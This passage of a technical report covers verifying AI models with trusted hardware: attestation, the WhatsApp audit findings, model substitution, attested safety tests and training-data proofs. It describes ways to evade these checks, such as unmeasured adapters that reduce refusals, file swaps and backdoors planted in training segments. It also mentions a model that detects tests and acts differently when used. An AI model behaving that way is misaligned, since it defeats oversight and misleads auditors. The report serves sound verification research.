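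A remaining weakness is that Cloudflare could show one hash to an early reader and a different hash to a later one. Its log is a simple list without the tree of hashes that typical transparency logs use, so the two readers would have to compare every entry to notice. Meta replied to the auditors that an attack would require Meta and Cloudflare to cooperate, and that future versions would depend less on trust in any one company.

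Meta also logs the hashes of its model weights and system prompts (the model's standing instructions) but keeps the files private. Outsiders can therefore see when the model changes but cannot inspect it.

A verifier that deals with several suppliers also has to handle reference values in different formats. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* include a common format, the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest, which was still a draft in early 2026.

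### Joining the processor and GPU reports

Large models usually run on GPUs, which the processor's launch measurement does not cover. An NVIDIA GPU with a TEE has its own root of trust and produces its own report. Schambach and colleagues describe how a program inside the confidential virtual machine checks this report. The program sends the GPU a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report with certificates that lead back to NVIDIA. The program checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of those certificates have been revoked. It then downloads reference values for the GPU's firmware and driver and compares them with the measurements in the report. The processor and GPU also establish a shared key to encrypt the traffic between them.

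The remote verifier still needs the result of the GPU check. The server can forward the GPU's report together with the processor's report, or the virtual machine can do the checking itself. Meta's virtual machines check their GPUs at startup and shut down if the check fails. A correct launch measurement then implies that the GPU passed, provided the checking software works. Birkholz and colleagues call a system with several attesters a composite device, in which a lead attester collects evidence from the other parts and passes it to the verifier.

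In early 2025, Meta's software turned on the GPU's confidential mode but never requested a report from the GPU. Hess and colleagues explained that an insider could have installed a device that imitated a protected GPU, recorded the data it received and passed the work to a real GPU with its protection off. The processor's report would still have been valid. Meta fixed this before launch.

In the WhatsApp service, the phone checks only the front-end server, which checks the servers that run the models. The user therefore relies on the front-end server's software to reject a faulty model server.

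### Putting M's weights into the report

The standard processor and GPU measurements do not include the model's weights, which are loaded after launch from a disk the operator controls. The serving program therefore has to hash the weights and put the hash in the report data.

Suppose M's weights take up 200 GB in 50 files. The program reads each file into protected memory, hashes that copy and loads the same copy onto the GPU. It then hashes the list of file names and their hashes to get a single value, w, which begins 9b1e. At 2 GB per second the whole process takes 100 seconds, so the program does it once at start-up and keeps w in protected memory.

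An hour later, the verifier sends a nonce, n. The program hashes n, w and its public key, k, together and gives the result to the chip as report data. It sends the verifier the signed report along with w and k. The signatures and certificates are valid, and the verifier makes these comparisons:

| Item in the report | Value received | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | 6d20… | Equals the measurement of the image that the verifier built from the reviewed source |
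| Firmware version | 24 | Equals the version in the chip's certificate and is at least the minimum, 23 |
| Debugging | Off | Must be off |
| Report data | c81f… | Equals the hash of n, w and k, which the verifier calculates |

Finally, the verifier compares w with the hash the developer committed to when M took safety test T. If they match, the server loaded the weights the developer committed to on the day of the test.

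This conclusion depends on the serving program's source code, because the chip signs whatever value the program puts into the report data. A badly written program could copy 9b1e… from a text file without reading the weights, and the report data would pass the same check. The verifier uses the launch measurement to confirm that the program was the reviewed one, which hashes the files.

An unmeasured setting can make the same report misleading. Suppose the program also reads a settings file from the operator's disk, and the file gives the location of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how M behaves. The operator adds an adapter that makes M less likely to refuse requests. The launch measurement is still 6d20…, w still begins 9b1e and every signature is valid, but users receive answers from a modified model. To prevent this, the program could also hash the settings and the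 adapter into the report data, or refuse to load adapters.

Hashing the weights too early causes a similar problem. Suppose the program hashes the 50 files on the operator's disk at 9:00, then opens them again at 9:05 to load them. If the operator replaces the files at 9:03, the report contains M's hash while the GPU runs another model. The nonce does not help, because it shows only that the chip signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the values in a report may be much older than its signature, and they make the signer responsible for ensuring that those values are still current.

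The list of file names matters too. Meta's system hashed the contents of each file in alphabetical order of file name but left the names out of the overall hash. In an example from Hess and colleagues, a folder contains one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones. Without changing the overall hash, an insider could move the long prompt into a file that the program ignores and put the short prompt into the file for long conversations. The same trick could make a program load the wrong weights from a folder that contains two sets. The auditors' detailed findings list this issue as unresolved. Meta answered that these private files contain no executable code and that its internal controls make such an attack harder.

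### What the auditors found in WhatsApp's service

Both kinds of error appeared in practice. Six Trail of Bits consultants spent a total of 12 working weeks on the WhatsApp review in February 2025 and found 28 issues, eight of high severity. The audit would get grade 2 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale because Meta paid for it. NCC Group (2025) also did an assessment for Meta.

One serious flaw was that the launch measurement did not cover a settings file that each virtual machine read from the host. An insider could add a line to this file setting LD_PRELOAD, which would load extra code that ran with full privileges and could record users' messages. The phone would still receive a valid report with the expected measurement. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Meta now limits which characters the settings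 can contain and blocks dangerous settings such as LD_PRELOAD.

Another flaw involved ACPI tables, the data an operating system uses to identify its hardware. These tables can contain small programs, and the host supplied them without any measurement. The auditors wrote a table that described a fake device. When the virtual machine started, the fake device's program wrote a value to a memory address, both chosen by the auditors. An attacker could use this to read messages or encryption keys. Meta changed the start-up software to check the tables.

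The auditors also altered a file so that it no longer matched its logged hash. The system detected the mismatch and printed an error, but still started the service. The measurement would not have revealed this problem, because the faulty start-up instructions were part of the approved image.

Two of the standard checks were also incomplete. The phone did not send a nonce, so an attacker who broke into a server once could keep its report and keys and reuse them later from any machine. The phone checked the firmware version number in the report but did not compare it with AMD's certificate, so firmware controlled by an attacker could report any number. Meta corrected both problems.

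Meta resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved, all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws came from how Meta had built and deployed the service, not from the basic idea of a TEE. The firm expects other companies to make similar mistakes. It also concluded that negative tests, which check whether a system rejects bad inputs, could have caught many of the problems.

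### The cost in speed

Hardware protection slows a system mainly when data or commands pass between chips. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with protection on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs. With well-configured software, inference (running a trained model to answer requests) lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, lost about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight.

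Training on eight GPUs slowed down more, by about 10% to 13%, because the GPUs constantly exchange data and have to encrypt it. For one model with 41 billion parameters, protection increased the time per training step from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, or 13%. When the same model used a more compact 8-bit number format, the increase was 24%.

Protection makes poorly configured inference much slower. It adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor sends the GPU a task. vLLM, a widely used serving program, sent about 185 tasks for each step of text generation, which adds up to about 2.3 milliseconds. The measured step time rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, and output fell by a third. In a synthetic test, recording the tasks in advance and sending them as a single batch reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

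The standard version of SGLang, another serving program, lost 34% to 39% of its throughput because protection forced the GPU to wait while each newly generated piece of text went back to the processor. With a patch, a larger model on one GPU lost less than 1% at every load level in the main test, though one combination of long prompts and long answers still lost 6.5%.

The loss also depends on the length of the answers. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, it was 14.4% with answers of 256 tokens (word fragments) and 1.1% with answers of 2,048 tokens. The GPUs exchange most of their data while they process the prompt, so a longer answer spreads the loss over more output.

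These figures come from a single machine. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection resists attack, and they did not measure how long attestation or start-up takes. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing company that would benefit from low figures, although they published their unfavourable results too.

Schambach and colleagues found a much higher overhead on an H200, a GPU from the previous generation. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the throughput overhead was 63% with one request at a time and 35% with 64 simultaneous requests. Some of the researchers work for Scontain, which also sells confidential-computing software. The two studies used different chips, models and serving programs, so they do not show how much of the gap comes from the hardware. An operator that has to meet an attestation requirement should measure the overhead on its own system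 before accepting the 1% to 3% figure.

### Several GPUs and whole racks

The largest models need many GPUs, so protecting a single chip is not enough. In NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, the direct links between GPUs carry unencrypted data. Meta acknowledges that someone with physical access might intercept this traffic, although it knows of no commercial equipment that can do so. Blackwell GPUs encrypt these links. Asad and Grunseid ran eight Blackwell GPUs together with protection on, which shows that protection can now span several GPUs.

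NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. NVIDIA says that its confidential computing now covers the full rack and that Vera Rubin systems are moving into full production. Its product page does not describe the reports a verifier would receive.

To verify a rack, the verifier needs 108 valid reports and must also know that they all come from parts of the same rack and that none is missing. Otherwise an operator could replace one GPU with an unprotected device and pass on a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere. Nertney and Gilson (2026), who work on attestation at NVIDIA, gave a conference talk in June on the company's method for confidential computing across several machines and the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and network switches as one system. They listed difficulties that NVIDIA had met, including binding separate components together,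 inconsistent implementations, and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

For a large training run, a verifier would also have to combine evidence from many racks. A run on 100,000 GPUs would need almost 1,400 NVL72 racks. Asad and Grunseid report that Blackwell GPUs in different machines cannot exchange data directly while protection is on, so the data have to pass through the CPUs. They did not measure how much this slows training. A new standard called TDISP could restore the direct route by bringing network cards inside the protected system, but the hardware and drivers they tested did not yet support it.

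## Showing that the deployed model is the one that was tested

An attestation report can show which weights a server has loaded. To check that the model now answering users is the one that passed a test, a verifier also needs a reliable record of which weights were tested. Otherwise a developer could test one model and serve another, which is called model substitution.

### Model substitution

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe the problem from the customer's side. A provider advertises one model, but the customer sees only the text that comes back. The provider could be running a smaller model from the same family, or a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and needs less memory. It might do this to save money or because the advertised model is overloaded. A dishonest provider can make the switch hard to detect by sending only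 some requests to the cheaper model, or by recognising well-known benchmark questions and answering those with the genuine one.

Even an honest provider can leave researchers unsure whether the deployed model is the one they tested. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, then withdrew it within four days. The model kept its name throughout, so researchers who had tested GPT-4o a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) use this case in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* to argue that a safety claim needs an identifier that always refers to the same system.

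They tested system_fingerprint, the most detailed identifier OpenAI supplied, which accompanied each answer and was supposed to identify the configuration behind it. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. Every request used the same account, prompt and settings, so they attribute the variation in fingerprints to OpenAI's systems.

| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
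|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Even dated model names, which are supposed to refer to fixed versions, produced dozens of fingerprints. The fingerprint also depends on the serving software and hardware, so this does not show that OpenAI changed the weights. The fingerprints did carry some information, since the undated name gpt-4o shared 121 of them with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's statement that the name pointed to that version. But a verifier who saw a new fingerprint could not tell a software update from a new model. OpenAI now marks the fingerprint field as deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

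### An attested safety test, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to tie a test result to a hash of the weights. They assume that the developer will not hand over its weights, that the auditor wants to hide the test questions from the developer, and that both use a rented machine that neither trusts. The method has three stages, each run inside a TEE.

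The optional first stage produces a smaller copy of the model. The developer checks the TEE's attestation report, encrypts the model so that only this TEE can read it, and uploads it. The TEE quantises the model, hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement that the quantised version came from the original.

In the second stage, a new TEE runs the test. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and questions. The TEE hashes what it receives and runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the measurements. It then signs a statement containing the hashes and a single overall score, and publishes it in a transparency log.

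Suppose T consists of 1,000 harmful requests and M refuses 970 of them. The statement would record that the approved audit software ran test code 40d7… with questions e2a3… on weights 9b1e…, and that the score was 97%. The public would not learn the questions or the weights, but a regulator could later check e2a3… against the auditor's copy of the questions.

The third stage checks the same hash in deployment. The serving TEE downloads the signed statement from the log and includes it in its own attestation report. When the developer uploads the weights, the TEE hashes them and stops unless the result is 9b1e…. Each user's session runs in a new virtual machine with empty memory. Every answer comes with a signed record that links it to the prompt, the weights' hash and the test score.

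The optional first stage can weaken this link. A developer could test the quantised copy, serve the full model, and use the first statement to connect the two. That statement proves how the TEE made the copy, but not that the two versions behave alike. In the prototype, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, while a 16-bit version scored 58.9%. Part of the gap came from the 16-bit version's larger context size. Their rates of toxic answers on ToxicChat, another benchmark, were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%. A verifier can get an exact match by requiring the developer to serve the version that was tested.

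The prototype ran the model in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, on ordinary processors without a GPU. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, the third of which tested summarising. It generated 1.84 tokens per second, at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without a TEE and $0.12 on a GPU without a TEE. The attested test was about 48 times as expensive as an ordinary GPU run. The figure of 21.7 times given by Schnabl and colleagues compares the processors without a TEE with the GPU. Most of the extra cost came from not using a GPU, so the low overheads that Asad and Grunseid measured on protected GPUs are a better guide to what such a test would cost now.

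### A test that hides the model and the questions

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reports a test of this kind on a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The model ran on a protected H100 GPU in Google's cloud. The questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. Staff at AVERI, an AI auditing institute, encrypted the questions and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute took part in a second test with its own private prompts. The developer never sees the questions, so they cannot leak into its training data, and auditors can reuse them on later models.

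Hiding code proved harder than hiding data. Each party would normally read the other's program before approving it, to make sure that it could not send secrets out of the TEE. The method lets a party hide parts of its code if an automatic check confirms that those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which uses the network. Rewriting all of Gemini's proprietary functions to meet this rule was too much work, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Google supplied the model and the machine, and its services also signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could not reproduce the operating system's builds.

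Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%, citing a 2023 NVIDIA article. They found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle. They also speculate that attestation could stop a model that tampers with its own test, because the hash would no longer match. This would require the software to keep measuring itself while the model ran, since a measurement taken at launch would not detect later tampering.

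The pilot covered only the test. To show that the result applies to the public Gemini service, Google would have to commit to the hash of the tested weights and check it inside an attested serving system, as in the third stage of *Attestable Audits*.

### Access to the model's internals

Questioning a model may not reveal abilities it conceals, or dangerous knowledge that its developer tried to remove but only partly did. Evaluators can look for these in the model's internal activity, but developers fear that such access would expose their trade secrets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes running the model in a TEE and giving evaluators a standard interface for requesting analytical signals about its internal computation without seeing the weights. A second component would control what leaves the TEE, because someone who collected enough signals might reconstruct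 valuable parts of the model.

The proposal classifies the underlying hardware protection as ready for production, but nobody has yet built and tested the proposed evaluation interface. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes the same gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have implemented.

### Attested guardrails

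A developer can also attest a safeguard without attesting the whole model. A guardrail is a program that screens an AI agent's inputs, outputs or actions. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, a public program containing an open-source guardrail starts inside a TEE, and the hardware measures it. The developer then loads its private agent, and everything the agent receives or sends passes through the public program. The attestation report includes a hash of the user's message and the reply, so users can check that this guardrail processed this reply without seeing the agent's instructions.

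The researchers made 210 attempts to alter the guardrail's code, the report or the reply, and verification failed every time. Guardrail checks and replies took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE, and producing each report took another tenth of a second. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a small ordinary one that could run the agent.

A valid report can accompany a poor safeguard. In the same experiments, the guardrail Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, so the other 46% would get through with a correct proof that the guardrail had run. A malicious developer can also study the open-source guardrail and search for wording that gets past it. The paper recommends that users insist on guardrails that the research community has tested, and warns developers not to advertise the proof as proof of safety.

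The prototype also left room for model substitution, because its attested program sent text to an outside service to run Llama Guard 3. The attestation report showed that the program had called the service, but users still had to trust the service to run the right model.

### Signed records of agents' actions

When an agent sends emails or makes payments, a verifier may need to know what it did and who approved it. An action evidence package is a signed record of an agent's action, the person or policy that authorised it, and the outcome. The agent's own software writes the record, so a modified system could produce a false one with a valid signature. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* proposes hashing the outcome with a nonce and including the hash in a signed hardware report that also contains a measurement of the model.

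The verifier then judges the action authorised, unauthorised or indeterminate, and separately judges the platform attested, contested or expired. An action can be authorised while the platform is contested, for example when an approved payment came from a machine running a different model. In a trial, the method detected a changed model measurement, an old report and a forged outcome. The trial used a software imitation of a security chip and a made-up value in place of a real model's hash, so it tested the logic of the scheme but not the security of any hardware.

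Agents also depend on information from tools. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that a provider could run the advertised model but invent the results of a tool, such as a web search, to steer what the agent does next. Evidence about the model alone would not reveal this.

### Checking answers without trusted hardware

A verifier who does not trust the hardware can examine the answers instead. The simplest method is recomputation, where a second party runs the same model on the same prompt and compares the results. Exact comparison fails in practice because different chips and software round numbers differently, and one changed word alters everything after it. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services running open models, with the random choice of words turned off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

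Comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each word is more sensitive and can reveal even a quantised copy. But these probabilities also vary with hardware and software, so the verifier has to allow some tolerance. Many providers release only a few of them per word, or none. Recomputation also requires the weights, the full prompt including any hidden instructions, and the random seed. A regulator might obtain all of these, but *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that a customer of a closed service never has them.

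Statistical fingerprinting requires only the service's answers. A verifier tests whether they follow the same pattern as text from a trusted copy of the model. This detects crude substitutions well. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier told different models apart with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models in the same family with about 80%. But when Cai and colleagues trained such classifiers to tell four models from their quantised copies, accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing.

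They also tried a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate. When the provider used a quantised copy for 20% of its answers, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, so it could not distinguish this provider from an honest one. Benchmark scores helped little, since Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates the share of answers that came from another model. A provider that recognises the test prompts can still answer them with the genuine model.

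A cryptographic proof can give much stronger evidence. The provider commits to its weights, then sends with each answer a proof that those weights produced it. The verifier doesn't need to see the weights or trust a chip maker. The difficulty has been the computing time these proofs require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters.

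Newer systems are far faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a cost of about 6.4 cents. Across the models tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof for Qwen2.5-32B is 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Under the paper's assumptions, a false statement has about a 1 in 2¹⁰³ chance of passing. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable currently suits open models.

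Anthropic's FlashProve hides the model's weights. According to Solberg, it proves about 111 tokens (word fragments) per second on one H100 for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick. Under its default policy, a proof covers only one token of the reply. According to Song, its proving time per GPU is 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary eight-GPU server needs to process the same prompt.

Both systems prove answers from a version of the model that uses whole numbers, whereas commercial services use floating-point numbers, whose rounding varies slightly between chips. The two versions do not always agree, and Sable's version chose the same next word fragment as the original Qwen2.5-32B in 86.3% of positions. A provider that wanted to prove its answers would have to serve the whole-number version, and the safety test should then use that version too.

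FlashProve-Next, Song's own system, avoids this by checking random samples of the computation that the service actually ran. With its default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass every time. Lowering that limit to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Under a setting that checks fewer samples, the prototype took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

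These methods suit different verifiers. An auditor who can obtain the weights can rerun a sample of answers, using roughly as much computation as it took to generate them. A customer with no special access can use fingerprints to detect a crude substitution of one model for another. Cryptographic proofs could serve customers who want strong evidence about a closed model, but given the overhead described above, a provider would probably prove only selected answers. Attestation adds much less overhead (Cai and colleagues measured a 3% loss of throughput on a busy server), but the verifier has to trust the hardware.

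### What production services let outsiders check

Several companies already run AI services in TEEs, mainly to keep users' data private. Outsiders can check more of a service when the company publishes more of its software. Schnabl and colleagues cite Apple's Private Cloud Compute as a system whose software anyone can rebuild and inspect. Google's Private AI Compute also uses attestation, but it compares its machines with "internal reference values", according to a Google brief quoted in noze's article *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Outsiders without those values cannot repeat the comparison. *OpenPcc* (2026) likewise describes Google's assurances as difficult to verify.

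Researchers can already see from Meta's public log when the model behind WhatsApp's service changes. If Meta also published a signed test result containing the tested model's hash, they could check whether the current model is the one that was tested.

*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a design Anthropic published with the security firm Pattern Labs in June 2025, aims to protect users' data and the model's weights. In this design, software measures each stage of start-up, and a separate server releases decryption keys only if the measurements are correct. Anthropic called the document "just a sketch", so it gives customers nothing to check.

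The AI company Cohere goes further on published code. Its *Security Model* says customers need not trust the company or the cloud provider, because they can verify Cohere's open, reproducibly built software themselves. Some firmware from the hardware and cloud suppliers remains closed. Access to the code matters because confidential computing does not protect users from a malicious software image supplied by the model's provider, or from an application that records their messages, as NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* warns.

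### Audit assurance levels

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading AI companies. These levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, whereas Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades measure how independent the audit is. The cost and readiness estimates date from January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain.

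| Level | Access | Evidence about the deployed model | Cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | API access and some internal information, for weeks or a few months | Mostly the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Partial access to internals, documents and staff, for months | Statistical signatures of the audited and deployed models | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
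| AAL-3, high | Full access over several years | Continuous monitoring and cryptographic records | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams | Hardware attestation and tamper-evident logs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Auditors start to check for substitution at AAL-2. Audits at that level can reveal carelessness and selective reporting, but they depend on the company not deceiving the auditors. The statistical signatures are a weak point. Cai and colleagues found that such methods can miss quantised copies, although auditors with access to the model's internals would have better data. Even in an AAL-2 audit, a verified weight hash would be stronger evidence that the deployed model is the one that was tested.

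Attested hardware alone does not raise an audit to AAL-4, the level meant to withstand a company or state that tries hard to cheat. AAL-4 also requires unannounced inspections, tests that take chips apart to look for tampering, and rewards for whistleblowers who report undeclared computing. An attested test of one model gives no evidence about a second, untested model on other machines.

### When the same weights behave differently

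A hash of the weights doesn't cover the system prompt, tools, safety filters or sampling settings, which also affect the model's answers. If the model was tested with an instruction to refuse dangerous requests and the deployed service leaves that instruction out, the hash still matches. The verifier can require the developer to attest these settings as well, but no list of settings can cover everything that users and outside websites will later send to the model.

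M might also detect that it is being tested, as Anthropic found some of its models do. It could then refuse a request during T and comply when a user makes the same request, even though its weights have not changed. Hiding the questions from the developer does not prevent this, because M still receives them as input.

T may also be a poor test, or the auditor may score it badly. In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, the score on the knowledge test was 51.4% with unreadable answers counted as wrong and 57.4% with them left out. A TEE would sign either figure, so a verifier needs to know the scoring rules as well as the score.

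The signed answers in that design could help expose such problems after release. A user who receives a dangerous answer can give a regulator the prompt, the answer and the signature. If the attestation is sound, the developer cannot attribute the answer to another version of the model, and the auditor can add the case to its next test.

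## Checking how a model was trained and on what data

A matching hash can show that the deployed model is the one that passed test T, but not how the developer made it. In the running example, the developer also claims that it trained M on dataset D. A file of weights contains no readable list of its training data, so a verifier needs a record of the training run and a way to check whether that record is true.

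### The training transcript

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call such a record a training transcript. It contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, the random seeds, and a series of checkpoints. The seeds determine everything random about the run, such as the starting weights and how the data is shuffled. Developers already save checkpoints during large runs, so keeping a transcript requires little change to how they work.

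The developer commits to the transcript as it goes along. Before training, it publishes the root of a tree of hashes over D, like the tree in a transparency log. It can later reveal one batch of documents and prove that the batch belongs to D without revealing the rest. During training, it publishes the hash of each checkpoint.

The verifier could then repeat the whole run, but Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) argues that this is unworkable because it would cost as much as the original training and developers are unlikely to hand over their data and weights. Choi and colleagues add that a government auditing this way would have to spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined.

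The method that needs less computation is to repeat randomly chosen segments of training, each running from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose M's run has 10,000 segments and the verifier picks number 4,217. It loads checkpoint 4,216, trains on the committed data for that segment with the committed code and seeds, and compares the result with checkpoint 4,217. This requires access to data and weights that may be confidential. Choi and colleagues assume that the developer trusts the verifier with both. For rival states, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure.

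### Why an honest rerun gives different weights

Comparing hashes would be the simplest test, but an honest rerun usually gives slightly different weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004 from left to right gets 1.00, because it rounds down to 1.00 after each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and may combine their results in a different order each time. The differences start tiny and grow over millions of training steps.

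*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) explains why this matters for security. Suppose an attacker takes over a training cluster and plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase triggers. Rerunning the training on clean machines would give weights with a different hash, but so would rerunning honest training, so the mismatch would not show that an attack had occurred.

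One remedy is to allow small differences. Choi and colleagues use a test from earlier research that divides the distance between the two versions of a checkpoint by the average distance the weights moved during the segment. Suppose the weights moved 10.0 units in the developer's run and 10.2 in the verifier's, and the two versions are 0.3 apart. The error is 0.3 / 10.1, or about 3%, so a verifier with a 5% tolerance would accept the segment. Raising the tolerance rejects fewer honest segments but makes cheating easier.

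Another remedy is to force the GPUs to add in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, did this for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs and got results that matched bit for bit. Training slowed by 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with sequences of 8,192. Cesarano and Monperrus call training "inherently non-reproducible", which is too strong for a set-up like this.

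In larger training runs, developers often split the arithmetic of each layer across several GPUs, which then have to add up their results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that the repeatable settings they tested cut the speed of this exchange by 64% to 89% for large additions, and they propose writing special software to avoid the loss. Different makes of GPU also add and round in different ways, so a verifier who wants an exact match needs the same kind of chip as the developer used.

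Faulty hardware also complicates checking, because chips occasionally corrupt a number without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate from published error rates that this happens 100 to 1,000 times in a run of 10 million GPU-hours. A verifier who insists on exact matches will therefore sometimes reject honest work, and a cheat could blame a deliberate change on a faulty chip.

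Cesarano and Monperrus recommend limiting the problem to training. Preparing the data and compressing the finished model can both be exactly repeatable, so a verifier can check those stages with ordinary hashes. For training, they suggest statistical comparison or hardware attestation, but note that neither yet exists at the scale of the largest runs.

### How many segments to check

Let f be the share of segments that are false, and suppose the verifier checks k segments at random. One check misses the fraud with probability 1 − f. All k checks miss it with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, so the chance of catching it is

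1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

To be 95% sure of catching a transcript in which 1% of segments are false, the verifier must check k segments, where 0.99ᵏ ≤ 0.05. This gives k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.07, so it must check 299 segments.

| False share of segments | Checks for 95% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of checks barely depends on the length of the run, but the share of training they repeat depends on how finely the developer divides it. 299 checks repeat about 3% of the training if it is divided into 10,000 segments, and about 30% if it is divided into 1,000. Shorter segments require more storage because they produce more checkpoints. Each checkpoint of a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 GB, so 10,000 of them would fill about 8,100 TB, even without the extra data needed to resume training.

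The formula assumes that a false segment always fails when the verifier checks it. If the tolerance lets half of the false segments pass, f is effectively 0.5%, and 95% confidence requires 598 checks. The formula also assumes that honest segments always pass. If one in a thousand fails by accident, 299 checks of honest segments have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm, so the verifier needs to recheck any segment that fails before accusing anyone.

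The developer must also commit to the whole transcript before learning which segments the verifier will check. Otherwise it could run those segments honestly and falsify the rest.

Finally, the formula treats all segments as equally important. A developer may need to falsify only one segment out of 10,000, perhaps to add a few documents that plant a backdoor, and 299 checks would have a 3% chance of catching it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that any check that uses much less compute than the original run will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points, and they concentrate on fraud that affects a substantial share of the data.

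### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

Researchers first used transcripts to settle who owned a model. In proof-of-learning, a method from 2021, the owner produces the checkpoints saved during training, and a verifier repeats some of the training segments between them. A thief who copies only the final weights does not have these checkpoints. The method only has to work against a thief who spends less on computing than the original training cost, since a thief who spent that much could train a model instead.

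Critics soon found ways to forge transcripts with little computation. A forger can pass off weights close to the stolen model's as random starting weights, and statistical tests for randomness are too loose to rule this out. A forger can also construct training examples, or add small distortions to real ones, so that each training step moves the weights in a chosen direction. Other researchers showed on small networks that forged transcripts can support false claims about the training data.

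The last result matters most for the claim about D, because a developer that lies about its data has the real weights, the real checkpoints and plenty of computing power. Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, proof-of-training-data, which has to withstand any forger with a feasible amount of computing power. The verifier should, with high probability, accept an honest transcript and reject a false one. They assume the developer will cheat only if it expects not to be caught.

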